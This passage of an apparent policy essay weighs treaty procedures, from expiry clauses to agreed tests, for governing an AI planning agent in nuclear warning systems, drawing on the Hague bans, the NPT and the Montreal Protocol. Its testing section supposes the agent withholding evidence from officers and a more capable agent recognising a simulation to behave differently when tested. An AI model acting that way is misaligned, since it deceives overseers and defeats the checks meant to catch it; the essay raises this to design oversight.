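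A clause of this kind would oblige the three powers to discuss the planning agent, but not to agree about it. The owner could keep the agent in service while talks dragged on, and the officers would come to depend on it. Drafters should specify what happens while the talks continue. One compromise would let the owner run a new agent beside the old system so that engineers could compare the results, but the officers responsible for warning would not see its output until the review ended. The review would need a deadline, since a rival might otherwise delay it for years to hold back a real improvement.

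### Rules with an expiry date

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed "to prohibit, for a term of five years," the dropping of explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". Some delegates had wanted a permanent ban. The American delegate William Crozier argued that balloons were then too inaccurate for bombing, but that later aircraft might hit military targets precisely and shorten wars. A temporary ban allowed governments to see how the technology developed before deciding on a longer-term rule.

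By the time the ban expired, the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. In 1907, governments renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference, which the First World War prevented from meeting. France, Germany and Russia did not sign the renewal, and it applied only in wars where every participant had accepted it. The expiry date had made the original ban easier to accept, but it gave the major powers a chance to leave just as aircraft were becoming useful.

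The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a safer expiry rule than New START. After 25 years, its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so failure to reach consensus could not by itself end the treaty. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START had no such rule and expired in 2026 without a replacement.

If the warning rule lasted three years, its parties would have to consider the planning agent at renewal, when all of them would expect changes. But the agent might operate for most of those three years before they considered it, and a crisis around the time of renewal could end the whole rule. Letting only the annex expire would be safer, because the general duty and the exchange of information would continue.

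### A framework with later protocols

States can also agree first on a general aim and a forum, then add binding limits in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on the gases that damage it. The Montreal Protocol added those limits 30 months later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also puts its limits in protocols, but its parties can add one only by consensus, so their attempt to agree on a protocol for cluster munitions failed in 2011.

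By then, a group of states had already banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty. Uppsala University (2026) recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons, with a clear goal, a deadline, voting and a role for campaigners. More than 100 states have joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Uppsala University argues that the treaty still makes using them more damaging to a country's reputation. Concern for reputation would help much less with the planning agent, because a protocol on nuclear warning has little effect unless nuclear-armed states join it.

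The three powers could negotiate a protocol on planning agents within a framework on nuclear warning, without reopening the protocol on image recognition. They would already have a forum, contacts and some experience of exchanging data. However, the power that owns the agent could still refuse to join the new protocol, and negotiations could take years. A framework is therefore better suited to a large change, such as a first limit on AI that threatens submarines, than to frequent updates.

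### Duties that depend on a test

A rule can also base duties on what a system does in an agreed test, so its drafters do not have to predict how the system will work. No arms control treaty yet does this for AI. SALT II used a related idea when it counted multiple-warhead missiles according to what each type of missile had done in tests.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes two criteria for extra oversight of military AI. A system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates particular risks, such as unpredictable escalation or performance that deteriorates after deployment. It must also contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it. The planning agent clearly meets the first criterion if it relies on machine learning. Whether it meets the second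 is less certain. Its owner could claim that pointing a sensor is not advice about lethal force, but drafting orders for bombers comes much closer to such advice.

In a more specific test, testers could give the agent simulated warnings, each with one piece of evidence that pointed to a harmless cause, and count how often the officers never received that evidence. The parties might require the owner to declare any agent that directs sensors, and to withdraw it if it withheld the evidence in more than 1% of cases.

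Such a test needs many trials. If the agent passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass them all only 5% of the time (0.99^300). They would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. They might have to repeat the trials after a major software update, and simulations could still miss the conditions of a real crisis.

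A test could still catch the agent before deployment, which no procedure for revising a treaty can guarantee. But the parties would have to keep the test up to date, because a more capable agent might recognise the simulation or withhold evidence in a way that nobody was measuring.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Who decides about the new agent | Likely speed | What could go wrong |
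|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose with lists | Its owner at first, then the parties together | Immediate for the general duty, one to two years for the list | The owner interprets the duty in its own favour |
| Majority adjustment | A required majority | About a year, or longer for a new kind of system | An outvoted power leaves |
| Promise to negotiate | All parties | No fixed limit | The owner deploys the agent during the talks |
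| Expiry date | Each party, at renewal | When the term ends | The rule lapses in a crisis |
| Framework with protocols | The states that join each protocol | Several years | The owner stays out |
| Agreed test | Testers, using a method the parties approved | Weeks or months, before deployment | The test is out of date or the agent behaves differently in it |

Most of these procedures would take at least a year to produce a specific limit on the planning agent. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold within a year. Faster meetings would help, but it matters more whether a new system is allowed or restricted before anyone has discussed it. A general duty restricts it from the start, and a test can show whether it complies. The slower procedures can then correct the details.

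*Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour. States would adopt binding bans on a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and develop non-binding technical standards on matters such as testing and the design of controls. Engineers could then revise the standards without states having to renegotiate the bans. The risk is that an army in a hurry would ignore the standards because they are not binding.

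### Objections to rules that change

Powerful states dislike being bound by changes they have not approved. As Pearson points out, the United States and China would not sign even the non-binding REAIM declaration in February 2026. They therefore seem unlikely to accept majority votes on rules for their nuclear warning systems. Supporters of majority voting can reply that a state consents to it in advance by joining a treaty that allows it, and that such votes can be limited to a technical annex.

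A right to opt out would make consent easier, but it can make a rule ineffective. The International Whaling Commission can change its rules by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected when the commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and legally resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Opting out of the warning rule would be less tempting if it also released the other parties from the same limit. A government would then have to weigh the value of its own agent against the danger of facing a rival's.

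A procedure that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. After a change of government, or during a crisis, two of the three powers might agree to cut the minimum review time from eight minutes to two. The parties could make this harder by requiring all three votes to loosen a rule but only two to tighten it. In nuclear warning, however, it is not always clear which change is safer. If further tests showed that the planning agent prevented false alarms, a single rival could block its use and keep everyone in more danger. Permission that expired unless the parties renewed it would let them learn from experience without giving up the limit.

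*Architecture Without an Architect?* raises a related problem with Maas's book, which sets no substantive goals for AI regimes because such goals may change. This keeps his framework flexible, but a regime also needs something that its members cannot easily revise. Under Krasner's distinction, the parties to the warning rule could change the list of functions or the number of minutes without changing the norm. They should have to negotiate a new treaty to give up the principle that people must be able to judge a warning for themselves.

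Others object that broad wording invites abuse. Rayón-Viña describes a trade-off between general language, which lasts longer but may cover too much, and precise language, which is easier to apply consistently but goes out of date. *Architecture Without an Architect?* gives the example of a 1984 American law against computer fraud which, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse. A duty to protect human judgement could likewise lead to complaints about the colours on an officer's screen. The owner of a dangerous agent could also exploit the vagueness by insisting that the agent merely helped its officers concentrate.

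Lists of examples can reduce this problem, particularly if they include permitted systems as well as banned ones. The dispute over Agreed Statement D suggests that negotiators should also state whether a ban covers technologies that do not yet exist. The American and Soviet negotiators had discussed this in 1972, but the text they signed was ambiguous enough for an administration to reverse the accepted reading 13 years later.

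Secrecy is a harder problem. The panels under the Montreal Protocol can draw on published science and on engineers who work with the gases, but outside experts would have no such access to a nuclear warning system. Governments keep even some tests of commercial models secret. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that the Trump administration arranged to examine advanced models before release, under a voluntary scheme with a classified benchmarking process. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* says that technical experts are under-represented in talks on military AI, and that armed forces worry about lacking the expertise to keep their rules current.

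Experts without access to the real system could design the test on an open model and a fictional warning network. Each government could then have its own cleared specialists run the test on the real agent and report only the result. A rival could not be sure that the report was honest, but the exercise would at least give each government a reason to look for the fault in its own system. The Standing Consultative Commission is a precedent for discussing sensitive questions in private, though its members represented governments and were not independent experts.

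None of these procedures can make governments want a limit. *Architecture Without an Architect?* criticises Maas for writing about what "we" should do without explaining why the states and companies with power over AI would do it. Rayón-Viña similarly asks what incentive those who benefit from secrecy or rapid change would have to restrain themselves. Maas answers doubts about the multilateral system by arguing that effective governance need not be a worldwide treaty, and that the political conditions for governing technology have often shifted suddenly.

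That answer depends on rules being ready when conditions change, and it is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A country that gives up autonomous drones may lose battles to one that keeps them, but submitting a warning agent to a test requires giving up much less. Each nuclear power also has a reason to want the others' agents tested, because a false alarm in a rival's system could lead to its destruction however good its own system is. It can hardly ask for those tests while refusing to test its own agent.
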